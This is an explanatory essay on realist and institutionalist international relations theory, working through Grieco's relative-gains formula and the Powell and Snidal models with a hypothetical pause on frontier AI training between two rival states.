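# Relative gains and the realist case against cooperation on AI

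## Anarchy, realism and the problem of cooperation

Realism is a school of thought in international relations, the study of how states deal with one another. Realists hold that states compete for power and security because no authority above them can protect them or hold them to their promises. They conclude that cooperation between rivals is hard to reach and sustain, even where every party would benefit. Scholars developed the argument with armies, alliances and trade in mind. It bears directly on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), because such systems could make whichever state has them much more powerful and could also endanger all states at once.

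Suppose two rival states, A and B, each have companies that train frontier AI. A mediator proposes that both stop training systems above a certain size for three years, to give researchers time to work out how to keep such systems under control. Analysts in both states conclude that their own country would be safer with the limit than without it, but A accepts the proposal and B refuses.

B's leaders could do this even if they were sensible, peaceful and convinced of the danger. They may reason that A, which is behind in making advanced chips, would spend the three years catching up, while B would gain nothing comparable. They may also suspect that A would keep training in a hidden data center and end up with a finished system. Either worry alone could be enough to defeat the proposal. These two worries make up most of the realist case against restraint on AI, meaning any deliberate limit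 or slowdown by one or more states. Both rest on a premise about the world A and B live in.

### Anarchy and self-help

That premise is anarchy, which here means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements or protect them, not disorder. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded the modern version of realism, treated anarchy as the ordering principle of the international system and contrasted it with the hierarchy inside a state. A company whose supplier breaks a contract can go to a court backed by the police. B has no such recourse if A breaks a treaty. The United Nations Security Council can authorize force, but member states have to supply the troops, and the United States and China can each veto any action against themselves.

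Waltz argues that anarchy leads to self-help: each state has to rely on the means it can generate and the arrangements it can make for itself. These arrangements include alliances, though an ally can withdraw its support.

Scholars call Waltz's theory neorealism, or structural realism, because it explains states' behavior more by anarchy and the distribution of power than by ideology or leaders. Earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau had attributed rivalry to a human will to power, which Waltz's theory did not need to assume. He compared states to firms in a market, where a firm that ignores its costs fails regardless of what its owners intended, and the survivors copy the successful firms. If he is right, B's refusal has little to do with who governs B, because a friendlier government would face the same pressure to refuse.

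The most explicit statement of the reasoning comes from Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, who derives it from five assumptions:

1. The international system is anarchic.
2. States always have some offensive military capability, and so can hurt one another.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
4. The most basic motive of states is survival.
5. States think strategically about how to survive, although they sometimes miscalculate, since rivals have reasons to misrepresent their strength and hide their aims.

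None of these implies conflict by itself, and the fourth describes a purely defensive aim. Mearsheimer argues that together they lead states to fear each other, depend on themselves and seek power relative to others.

The case of A and B depends heavily on the assumption about intentions. B may correctly judge that A's government is peaceable, but intentions can change quickly, and A will still have whatever it has built by then. One can object that governments are never certain of each other's intentions and act on probabilities all the time, so a small chance of aggression might be worth accepting in return for a large gain in safety. Realists answer that the survival of the state is at stake, which leaves no second chance to correct a mistake. The strength of that answer depends on how much harm A could do with its share of the gains. It is much stronger if advanced AI could give a state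 a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals, including by defeating their nuclear deterrent.

### How much power is enough

Realists agree that anarchy pushes states to compete but disagree about how far. Defensive realists, such as Waltz, think that states seek enough power to be secure and care most about keeping the position they have. A state that seeks more tends to frighten others into combining against it, and conquest is usually expensive. *The Best Defense*, a National Interest review of Mearsheimer's 2001 book on great-power politics, presents the defensive view as qualified optimism: where geography, technology or social organization favors the defender, states will stop well short of hegemony (dominance over the whole system), and all can in theory be safe at once.

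Offensive realists think that states seek as much power as they can get. Mearsheimer, the best-known of them, argues that a state is more secure the greater its military advantage over others, and that the ideal is to be the hegemon, whose survival is almost guaranteed. Like Waltz, he assumes that states want to survive, and he argues that the structure of the system drives them to think offensively. He is equally firm three decades later in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026), which surveys 226 years of great-power competition and treats it as endemic to the modern system of industrialized states. A summary of the article in the magazine India's World quotes his explanation: "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete."

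A defensive realist would ask whether B would still be secure under the limit. If B could withstand whatever A did with its gains, B could let A catch up somewhat. An offensive realist would expect B to refuse any limit that took away a chance of pulling ahead, and would be surprised that A had accepted unless A was losing the race. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether advanced AI helps attackers more than defenders, which is hard to settle in advance. For example, an AI system that finds flaws in software can help its owner both repair them and break into someone else's machines.

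Both schools accept that rivals sometimes cooperate. Mearsheimer points out that Germany and the Soviet Union cooperated against Poland in 1939, and the two superpowers signed arms control agreements during the Cold War. He thinks rivals can make deals that roughly reflect the distribution of power and address the fear of cheating. The realist claim is that cooperation is difficult, so a single successful treaty does not refute it.

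### Two games

Game theory offers a compact way to describe what A and B face. Each state can cooperate, which here means keeping the limit, or defect, which means training beyond it. Every combination of choices gives each state a payoff, and a higher number is better for that state. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first in each cell and B's second.

The prisoner's dilemma has these payoffs:

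| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by breaking it. If B breaks the limit, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. A does better by defecting in both cases, and since the game is symmetrical, so does B. Both therefore defect and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Neither can do better by changing course alone, because a state that cooperated while the other defected would drop from 2 to 1.

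The trust dilemma, which many writers call the stag hunt, differs in two numbers. Mutual cooperation now pays 4, and defecting alone pays 3:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The older name comes from a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them hold their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A hunter should stay only if he expects the others to stay. A's best choice now also depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and defecting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better when *p* is above one half. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, so two states that both want the limit can still end up without it because each doubts the other.

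Reassurance can solve a trust dilemma, because once B is convinced that A will keep the limit, B wants to keep it too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance achieves nothing, since B gains by defecting even when it is sure that A will keep the limit.

The game that describes frontier AI depends on what a state expects to happen if it alone goes ahead. A government that expects to dominate its rivals will rank that outcome first, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A government that mainly fears loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it, may prefer that nobody goes ahead. Two governments may also expect different outcomes, in which case neither payoff table fits both.

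### The institutionalist reply

Neoliberal institutionalists, the main academic rivals of neorealists, agree with them that states are self-interested and that no authority stands above them. But they deny that pessimism about cooperation follows. They argue that self-interested states can sustain cooperation under anarchy when institutions supply information and the states deal with each other repeatedly.

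Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, trace much of the variation in cooperation to how far interests overlap, how many players there are, and the "shadow of the future", which is how much later dealings weigh in a present decision. The effect of later dealings is easiest to see in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two players. Axelrod (2006), in *The evolution of cooperation*, first published in 1984, reports computer tournaments between strategies for this repeated game. The most robust strategy was tit for tat, a very simple rule that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

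The payoffs above show why the rule can work. Suppose A and B play once a year, and A gives next year's payoff a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, relative to this year's. If B plays tit for tat and A always cooperates, A receives 3 every year, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − *w*). If A always defects, it receives 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, for a discounted total of 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is worth at least as much when *w* is one half or more. Alternating between defection and cooperation beats steady cooperation only when *w* is below one half. So A can keep the limit out of self-interest, without a court or police to enforce it, if it cares enough about future years.

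Institutions enter the argument because real states do not automatically face such a simple game. Mearsheimer, though a critic, fairly describes how institutionalists think rules can help. Rules can make states deal with each other more often, so that each has more to lose from a breach. They can link issues, so that a state caught cheating on AI might lose trade benefits. They can provide information, which makes cheaters easier to catch and gives their victims early warning. They can also make agreements easier to negotiate and monitor. For A and B, this might mean a limit reviewed every six months, with inspectors, a standing office to handle complaints, and access to chips as the reward for compliance.

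Institutionalists concede that this works less well in military affairs. Mearsheimer cites one of them, Charles Lipson, on the danger of "swift, decisive defection". Tit for tat requires the victim to suffer one betrayal before retaliating. That is tolerable when the betrayal is a tariff, but much less so when it is a breakout, in which a state leaves or breaks a limit and reaches a decisive capability before the others can respond. A state that expects to win outright in the first round has no reason to worry about retaliation in the second, so the calculation above, which assumes that the game continues, no longer applies.

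### Two separate objections

Even where the institutionalist reply succeeds, it addresses only one of B's two worries, that A will cheat. Cheating means breaking an agreement, secretly or openly, while the other side keeps it. Institutions aim to deter cheating largely through verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement. B's other worry would remain even if A were completely honest.

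A state's absolute gain from an agreement is what it gets compared with having no agreement, and its relative gain is what it gets compared with what its partner gets. Suppose the three-year limit is worth 3 units of security and wealth to B and 6 to A. B's absolute gain is 3, and a state that looked only at absolute gains would sign. B's relative gain is −3, because A gains 3 units more. Realists expect B to give that gap some weight. Joseph Grieco, the political scientist who pressed this point against the institutionalists in 1988, expressed it in a formula.

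Mearsheimer rejects the suggestion that relative gains would stop mattering once states could no longer cheat each other. A state that gains more can turn the difference into military advantage, then use it to coerce or attack the other long after the agreement has ended, even if both sides kept every term. He also observes that the prisoner's dilemma, as institutionalists use it, leaves out this worry because each player cares only about its own payoff. Robert Keohane, the leading institutionalist, admitted in 1993 that he had made "a major mistake" in underemphasizing how states divide the gains.

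An agreement can also fail because each side has a reason to cheat, even if neither would gain on the other by keeping it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation gives both sides the same payoff of 3, yet both have a reason to defect. The two problems need different remedies. Inspectors might find A's hidden data center, but they cannot stop A from gaining more than B from a pause that both observe. Better terms might even out those gains but still leave B exposed to a secret program.

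The two worries overlap in one place. A state that cheats successfully also gains on its victim, since it gets 4 in the prisoner's dilemma while the victim gets 1. A state that cares only about its own payoff fears cheating because being cheated leaves it with 1, when it could have had 2 by defecting as well. A state that is sensitive to relative gains has the further reason that it would fall behind the cheater.

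## The relative-gains argument

Scholars still argue over Waltz's version of B's worry about falling behind. In *Theory of International Politics*, he wrote that insecure states considering cooperation must ask not "Will both of us gain?" but "Who will gain more?" If one state gains twice as much as the other, it may use the surplus for "a policy intended to damage or destroy the other." Waltz was writing about insecure states, and much of the later dispute is about how much insecurity states generally face.

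If V is a state's own gain from an agreement and W is its partner's, the state's relative gain is V − W. Both gains are measured against having no agreement, so a state can make a relative gain even if its lead shrinks under the agreement. Suppose B is ahead of A, and that over three years A's strength would grow by 10 units and B's by 5 without a limit, but by 12 and 9 with one. The limit gives B a gain of 4 and A a gain of 2, so B's relative gain is 2. B's lead shrinks by 3 units with the limit, but it would have shrunk by 5 without it.

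Who gains more also depends on whether one counts differences or proportions. If A has 200 units of strength and B has 100, a gain of 3 each lowers the ratio of A's strength to B's from 2 to about 1.97. Gains of 6 for A and 3 for B would preserve the ratio but widen the difference. The best-known version of the argument uses differences, so an agreement that is equal by that measure slightly favors the weaker side in proportional terms.

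### From anarchy to refusal

That version comes from *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco 1988), a reply to Axelrod, Keohane and other institutionalists, who had accepted anarchy as a premise and still reached hopeful conclusions. Grieco thought they had accepted only part of what anarchy means. They recognized that no one enforces promises between states but left out that no one protects states from attack. He quotes the French realist Raymond Aron, who wrote that relations between states take place "within the shadow of war."

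A state in that position cannot count on its partner staying friendly. Waltz thought this uncertainty was enough to obstruct cooperation, even when neither side's character or immediate intentions stood in the way.

The next step is Mearsheimer's point that a state can turn its gains into power. Some gains convert more easily than others. A lead in one industry can give a government power over countries that depend on its products, while a treaty that protects migrating birds may benefit one country more than another without making it more dangerous. For A and B, three years of progress in chipmaking would convert easily. A better understanding of how to control AI systems might convert less easily, though it could also make those systems more useful to an army.

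Finally, a state's power in a conflict depends on how its strength compares with its rival's. A state whose army grows by a tenth while its rival's grows by a half has more soldiers than before but is probably less safe. Together, these steps explain how a government could sensibly turn down a profitable agreement because its partner would profit more. They do not show that it always will. The conclusion is weaker if war between the two is very unlikely, if the gains add little to either state's power, or if the gap is too small to change who would win.

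### Grieco's formula

Grieco calls states that reason this way "defensive positionalists." They are positional because they judge an agreement partly by where it leaves them in relation to others, and defensive because they mainly want to avoid losing ground. Their basic aim, in his words, is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities." He expresses the idea in a formula:

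U = V − k(W − V)

U is the agreement's value to the state after accounting for the gap, and k is the state's sensitivity to relative gains. If k is 0, the state considers only its own gain. The larger k is, the more each unit of the partner's advantage lowers U.

If an agreement gives a state 4 and its partner 6, then the state's U is 4 − k(6 − 4) = 4 − 2k. The state accepts only if k is at most 2, because U is negative when k is larger. If k is 3, U is −2, and the state rejects an agreement that would have left it 4 units better off. Its partner's U is 6 + 2k, which is positive for any k, so the partner accepts.

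More generally, a state that gains less than its partner accepts only if k is at most V/(W − V). In the table, the state's own gain stays at 4 while its partner's gain rises.

| Own gain (V) | Partner's gain (W) | Largest k at which the state accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | any |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.5 |

The state that gains less from Waltz's two-to-one split will therefore refuse it if its k is above 1. The three-year limit on AI is such a split, worth 3 to B and 6 to A, so B refuses it under the same condition.

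Making an agreement more valuable does not help if the proportions stay the same. If both gains in the example are multiplied by ten, to 40 and 60, the state still accepts only if k is at most 2. At k = 3 the larger agreement is worse, with a U of −20 instead of −2. This runs against an older hope about European integration. The political scientist Ernst Haas had suggested that West European governments were arguing less about how to divide the gains and more about how to increase them.

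Dividing the formula by 1 + k gives V − rW, where r = k/(1 + k), a form that is convenient in games. The state accepts if V is at least rW. When k is 2, r is two thirds, so if W is 6, the state accepts if V is at least 4.

Grieco's prose is stricter than his formula. He writes that a state "will decline to join, will leave, or will sharply limit its commitment" if it believes its partners are gaining more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, shows the mismatch with an agreement worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other. The first state should refuse under the prose rule but accept under the formula, because with k at 0.7 its U is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive. Lieshout concludes that the formula does not express what realists mean. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that Grieco overstates the case in his prose, since a small gap with a partner that poses little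 threat is a poor reason to give up a large gain.

Lieshout also objects that Grieco neglects the status quo. A state may join an alliance even though it hates that its ally will gain far more, because a common enemy would otherwise certainly destroy it. Measuring V and W against what would happen without an agreement partly solves this problem, since escaping destruction then counts as a very large V. But the ally may be escaping destruction too, which would make W very large as well, so applying the formula requires estimating both.

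### What raises and lowers k

Grieco does not treat k as a fixed trait of a country. The same government can have a low k toward one partner and a high k toward another, and he expects k to be higher when:

- the partner is a long-term adversary and not a long-time ally;
- the agreement concerns security more than economic well-being;
- the state's relative power has been declining;
- the gains convert easily into capabilities in the same field;
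- those capabilities, and the influence they bring, carry over easily into other fields.

Grieco places states close to war at the high end of the range for k, and what the political scientist Karl Deutsch called pluralistic security communities at the low end. These are groups of separate states with real assurance that they will not fight each other. Deutsch's examples were Canada with the United States and Norway with Sweden. Grieco compares k to a coefficient in Lewis Richardson's mathematical model of arms races, which measures how strongly a state feels it must match each increase in a rival's weapons.

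Grieco insists that k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, stays above zero even between allies, because alliances can end. Institutionalists had expected relative gains to matter in fewer cases. Keohane expected them to obstruct cooperation only where states pursue goods such as status, which one state can have only if others have less of it. Charles Lipson expected states to care about relative gains only in security matters. Lipson and Grieco would both expect relative gains to matter in an agreement between military rivals on a technology with military uses. They disagree about trade between friendly states, where Grieco looked for evidence.

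### Envy, zero-sum games and haggling

A state that resents a neighbor's success, or wants to be first for its own sake, also compares gains. Oran Young, a scholar of international institutions, took realists to be describing states that seek the highest possible rank. Joanne Gowa, reviewing Axelrod's book, suggested that a state might show "negative altruism," valuing a gap in its own favor as well as its own gain. Grieco replied that some states may be like this, but that realists claim only that all states fear a gap will strengthen another state.

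His formula goes beyond that limit because it rewards a gap in the state's favor as heavily as it penalizes one against it. If a measure leaves a state 1 unit worse off and its rival 4 units worse off, then U = −1 − k(−4 + 1) = −1 + 3k. This is 2 when k is 1, so the state would accept a loss to inflict a bigger one on its rival. A purely defensive state would apply k only when W is larger than V. Restricting k in this way does not change the examples in which the state gains less than its partner, but it does affect how aggressive we assume states to be.

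States concerned about relative gains also have more room for agreement than players in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. An agreement worth 5 to each side has a U of 5 for both, however large k is, so both would sign it. The contest becomes zero-sum only if states care only about the gap, because a lead of 2 for one is then a deficit of 2 for the other.

Ordinary haggling is harder to distinguish from concern for relative gains. A state that only wants more for itself may also reject 4 when its partner gets 6, hoping to move the terms to 5 each. If no better offer is coming, the haggler eventually takes the 4, while a state with k at 3 walks away. That state would even prefer an agreement worth only 3 to each side, which gives it a U of 3. But a haggler has good reason to sound like a state that is ready to walk away.

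The formula does not include fear of cheating, and strict enforcement can even make an agreement less attractive. Suppose that a loosely observed agreement gives one state a gain of 3 and the other a gain of 4, and that inspections would raise these gains to 4 and 6. If the first state's k is 2.5, it values the loose version at 0.5 and the strict one at −1. It would sign the loose version and refuse the strict one, even though the strict one would increase its own gain.

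### The Tokyo Round codes

Grieco's main evidence comes from the Tokyo Round, the trade negotiations held from 1973 to 1979 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. Tariffs had already fallen a long way, so the negotiators also wrote codes on other obstacles to imports, such as technical standards that foreign goods fail to meet and governments' habit of buying from domestic firms.

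Grieco deliberately tested realism on economic relations among rich Western countries rather than on military rivals, where concern about relative gains would have been easier to find. The Western countries were mostly allies and met constantly in shared institutions, so realism was least likely to succeed there and institutionalism should have done best. Methodologists call this a crucial test, because a result in realism's favor would both confirm it and refute its competitor. Grieco added that institutionalists who wanted an equally demanding test of their own theory should look at military dealings between East and West.

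In *Cooperation among Nations*, Grieco (1990) therefore used archival material to examine whether the United States and the European Community complied with the codes from 1980 to 1987, how they settled disputes, and how far they developed the rules. He then tested both theories against this record. If institutionalists were right, the trouble should have come mainly from fear of cheating, and the codes' procedures for sharing information and settling disputes should have eased it. If realists were right, a partner that expected to gain less than the other should have held back even where it could trust the other to comply. Grieco concluded that realism explained the partners' behavior better.

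He had pointed to similar cases in 1988, drawing on other scholars' research. A European plan for economic and monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976, apparently because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought they were carrying too much of the burden while West Germany took too much of the gain. Norway opposed a Scandinavian trade arrangement for years but dropped its opposition at the end of the 1960s, once it was less worried about whether it would get a satisfactory share of the gains alongside Sweden.

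These cases show that governments care about how an agreement divides the gains. It is less clear whether they care for the reason Grieco gave. Milner (1992), in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, objected that Grieco had not tested his explanation against domestic ones. This is a serious gap in a study of trade barriers, because protected industries lobby to keep the barriers. A European manufacturer that sold to a national telephone monopoly had reason to resist open bidding whether or not America would gain more than Europe. Milner expected the biggest advances in understanding cooperation to come from theories of domestic politics, which she thought the whole literature had neglected.

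Haggling is another possible explanation. Milner quotes Grieco's view that strains in international institutions may come from a failure to achieve "a balanced sharing" of gains and costs. A government might complain about an unbalanced agreement because it feared its partner's future power, or merely because it thought it could get better terms. Telling these motives apart would require cases in which a state rejected the final offer it received, knowing it would go without a gain, or documents showing that officials worried about what the partner would do with its share. Such documents are especially unlikely for the United States and Western Europe, where few officials can have been thinking about war with each other. If Grieco is right about the codes, his result is impressive because he found fear of a partner's power where it was unlikely.

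### Whether the claim can fail

Because k is a free coefficient, the formula can fit almost any outcome. One can explain a state's refusal of an unequal agreement by saying its k was high, and its acceptance by saying its k was low. Used this way, the theory would not rule out any outcome, so it would not explain any. Keohane and Martin (1995), two leading institutionalists, called relative gains a "muddled question."

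Realists can answer that Grieco said in advance what raises or lowers k. Before researchers know whether two states signed an agreement, they can check whether the states are old enemies, whether the weaker is catching up and whether the gains have military uses. The theory predicts that unequal agreements should fail more often between adversaries than between allies, and more often over weapons technology than over tourism. It would be in doubt if adversaries regularly accepted unequal agreements on military technology without compensation, or if allies rejected unequal agreements just as often as enemies did. Grieco also chose to study the Tokyo Round to give realism a fair chance of failing.

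This answer defends the claim that k varies with circumstances. It does less to defend the claim that k is always above zero, because a very small k is practically indistinguishable from zero. Grieco also does not weight his conditions, which can push k in opposite directions. In the 1980s Japan was an American ally, which should have kept k low, but many Americans thought their country was losing ground to Japan in industries with military uses, which should have raised it. A realist could explain either a generous or a suspicious American policy after the fact. Testing the theory on such a case would require first estimating k from evidence other than the decision it is supposed to explain.

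Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal built formal models to specify more exactly when relative gains matter. In these models, the effect of relative gains depends on conditions such as the number of states. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a published exchange, Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) disagreed about how much the models captured. Grieco argued that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. He may well have been right about Powell's model, but each added source makes it harder to say beforehand how large k should be.

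## When relative gains block an agreement: the formal models

One way to estimate k before a state decides is to ask why the state would care about its partner's gain, as Powell did in the *American Political Science Review* in 1991. Snidal, writing in the same journal that year, assumed that states have this concern and asked how much cooperation it would prevent. After their articles, the dispute was less about what states want and more about when a partner's gain is dangerous.

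### Powell and the cost of war

Realists and institutionalists had mostly explained their disagreement by assuming that states have different preferences. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) gives all states the same preferences and varies the constraints they face, above all the cost of using force. Each state wants as much as possible for itself and does not care what others get. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Miller (updated 2025) compares this to economics, where a monopolist and a firm with many competitors behave differently, but economists assume that both maximize profit.

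In outline, two states in Powell's game trade for two rounds and can also go to war:

1. Each state decides how far to open its market. Each would like to keep its own barriers while the other lowers its barriers.
2. The results of this first round affect how well each state would do in a war. Either can now attack.
3. If neither attacks, they trade again, and a state that was cheated in the first round can retaliate by closing its market.

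If war is so destructive that no state would start one, the threat of retaliation keeps trade open, as institutionalists expect. If war does little damage, a state that cheats in the first round becomes stronger and can attack before it suffers retaliation. Cooperation then collapses, as realists expect, even though keeping the bargain would have given both sides the same gain.

The same reasoning applies to an agreement that both sides would honor but which benefits one of them more. In a smaller example with invented numbers, the three-year limit on AI is again worth 3 to B and 6 to A. After it ends, there is future income worth 40, which the two states split evenly if they stay at peace. A war would give the winner all 40 and cost each side c. Without the limit, the two are equally strong, so attacking would bring either of them 0.5 × 40 − c = 20 − c on average, which is worse than the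 20 it gets from peace. If A's larger gain under the limit raises its chance of winning to 70%, attacking would bring A 0.7 × 40 − c = 28 − c on average, which is better than peace if c is below 8.

If A attacks, B can expect 0.3 × 40 − c = 12 − c from the war, plus the 3 it gained from the limit.

| Cost of war (c) | A's return from attacking | A's return from peace | B's total with the limit | B's total without it | Does B sign? |
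|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 20 | 13 | 20 | no |
| 6 | 22 | 20 | 9 | 20 | no |
| 10 | 18 | 20 | 23 | 20 | yes |

B cares only about its own total in every row. But an observer who applied Grieco's formula to B's decisions would conclude that B's k was above 1 in the first two rows and no higher than 1 in the third. In this example, k summarizes how dangerous A's extra gain would be to B, and that danger depends on the cost of war.

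B may prefer to give A some of its income to avoid a war, which would cost each state c. A will stay at peace if it gets at least 28 − c, so when c is 6, B could offer it 22 and keep 18. The limit adds 3, giving B a total of 21, so it would sign. When c is 2, B would have to offer 26, leaving it with a total of 17, so it would still refuse. If B never has to concede more than the minimum that prevents an attack, it refuses the limit when c is below 5. A government may therefore reject an unequal agreement because it expects to be forced into concessions later, even if it thinks war is unlikely.

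A could try to solve the problem by promising never to use its extra strength. B would sign if it believed the promise, but under anarchy nobody can enforce it, and A will be tempted to break it after growing stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds a common mechanism behind preventive wars, preemptive attacks and conflicts over issues that affect future bargaining power. In all of them, a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war. B therefore has reason to refuse a limit on AI that would suddenly make A stronger, but a limit that slowed a shift already under way could make both states safer.

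The example also complicates the institutionalist argument about patience. The future income of 40 could be 4 units a year if each state gives next year's income a weight of 0.9 relative to this year's, since 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. If the weight were 0.8, the same 4 units a year would be worth only 20 today, and A would attack only if war cost it less than 4. A more patient A will therefore accept a higher cost of war, because it cares more about the years when it would enjoy the proceeds. The repeated prisoner's dilemma does not capture this effect because, as Miller also points out, neither player can get rid of the other.

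He also argues that gains are always relative when states bargain over anything worth fighting for, because a larger share for one side is a smaller share for the other. That is true of the 40 units of future income, but not of the limit, which creates 9 units that neither state would otherwise have. B cannot accept its part of the 9 without weakening its claim to the 40.

### Snidal and the two games

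Powell's approach explains where the concern for relative gains comes from. To measure how much cooperation it prevents, it is simpler to assume the concern and vary its strength, as Snidal did. A state in his model gives a weight of r to the gap between its own gain and its partner's, and a weight of 1 − r to its own gain. If V is its own gain and W its partner's, it values an agreement at:

(1 − r)V + r(V − W) = V − rW

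This is the rescaled form of Grieco's formula. At an r of 1, the state considers only the gap.

Applying V − rW to every payoff in the earlier games between A and B shows how the concern changes them. The payoffs are illustrations and do not come from Snidal's article. With r at 0.5, the prisoner's dilemma becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1.5, 1.5 | −1, 3.5 |
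| **A defects** | 3.5, −1 | 1, 1 |

The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a harsher one. Cheating a cooperating partner now brings an extra 2 units instead of 1, and mutual cooperation is worth only half a unit more than mutual defection, down from 1 unit.

In the repeated game, a state that always cooperates with a partner playing tit for tat gets 3 − 3r every year. If it always defects, it gets 4 − r in the first year and 2 − 2r in every later year. Cooperation is worth at least as much if the weight *w* that the state gives to next year's payoff is at or above:

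*w* = (1 + 2r)/(2 + r)

Alternating between defection and cooperation also stops being attractive at this value.

| r | Equivalent k | Lowest *w* that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.91 |
| 1 | no finite value | 1.00 |

One can read *w* as the chance that the two states will still be dealing with each other next year. States that are indifferent to relative gains can sustain the limit if that chance is 50%, but states with an *r* of 0.5 need 80%. At an *r* of 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are each worth 0 to both states, so neither benefits from the limit.

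Because both sides gain equally from cooperation in this game, the only obstacle is the temptation to cheat. An unequal division can rule out cooperation altogether. If mutual cooperation gave A 5 and B 3, then at an r of 0.5, B would value mutual cooperation at 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 and mutual defection at 1, so B would not cooperate however patient it was.

In the trust dilemma, mutual cooperation is now worth 4 − 4r, and defecting against a partner that cooperates is worth 3 − r. Defecting gives the higher payoff once r is above one third, which corresponds to k above one half. Defecting was already better against a partner that defects, so above this threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments that wanted the limit and trusted each other to keep it would then both prefer to break it, unless a risk of catastrophe changed the payoffs again.

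Even when r is below one third, concern for relative gains raises the level of trust that cooperation requires. A should cooperate only if it thinks the probability that B will cooperate is at least (1 + r)/(2 − 2r). This threshold is 50% when r is 0, 75% when r is 0.2, and 100% when r is one third. A fairly mild concern for relative gains can therefore block an agreed limit between governments that have only moderate confidence in each other.

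If the two states meet repeatedly, though, they can recover cooperation more easily if they started from a trust dilemma. At an *r* of 0.5, they need a *w* of only one third, compared with 0.8 for states that started from a prisoner's dilemma. This agrees with Snidal, who finds that relative gains matter much less if two states did not start in a prisoner's dilemma. He does accept that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states and give an important reason for treating anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma.

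Concern for relative gains may also delay an agreement without preventing it. Ebina (2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* ("Relative gains and the dynamics of international negotiation"), models governments that bargain through negotiators they choose. In the model, repeated negotiations can eventually bring the two sides to an outcome where neither can gain more without the other losing, however much they care about relative gains. But when they care a great deal, each round improves the terms more slowly, and the governments have less incentive to return for another. That would be a serious problem for an agreement to limit a fast-moving technology.

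### More than two states

A state with several rivals can lose ground to its partner and still gain on the others. Suppose an agreement gives one state 4, its partner 6, and an excluded third state nothing. The first state falls 2 behind its partner but moves 4 ahead of the outsider. If it worries equally about both, its relative position improves by 1 on average, so it would sign even if it cared only about relative gains. In a world of two states, it would refuse the same terms if r, the weight it puts on relative gains, were above two thirds.

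With n states of similar importance, the weight on the partner's gain therefore falls from r to r/(n − 1). The next table applies this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, assuming that two of the n states are playing, that their choices do not affect the others, and that r is 1, the most extreme case.

| Number of comparable states (n) | Weight on the partner's gain | Lowest *w* that sustains cooperation |
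|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.57 |

Adding a third state makes the biggest difference. With eleven states, those that care only about relative gains behave almost like those that care only about their own gains, which need a *w* of 0.5 to cooperate. Snidal concluded that relative gains cannot support the general realist case against cooperation, although they may affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate the system.

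In *Trading with the Enemy*, Liberman (1996) used a similar argument to predict that relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. Alliances shift in a system with several great powers, so reducing trade with one of them is unlikely to make a state safer. He expected the countries that threatened each other most to gain little on each other through trade. He also pointed out that economic conflict can make a rival more dangerous. A government that considers only the gap in gains will overlook this. In the example with A and B, refusing the limit left B at peace with 20, but B could end up with less if the refusal convinced A that B was hostile.

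Snidal's result assumes that the states are comparable, which is the weak point in applying it. A government that fears one rival far more than the rest is close to the two-state case, even though there are nearly 200 countries. If it gives that rival 90% of its attention, the rival's gain has a weight of 0.9r, regardless of how many small countries there are. The relevant number is therefore how many states could threaten that government.

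In the 1993 debate published by Grieco and colleagues, Grieco attacked Snidal's assumptions. Snidal replied with a further proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, which he said did not depend on the disputed assumptions. Powell's reply discussed when it is useful to explain states' behavior by their preferences and when by the constraints on them. Snidal and Powell both said their work drew on realism as well as institutionalism. Snidal's proof supports the institutionalists if several powers matter, but if only two do, his model gives relative gains their full effect, and he and Grieco nearly agree.

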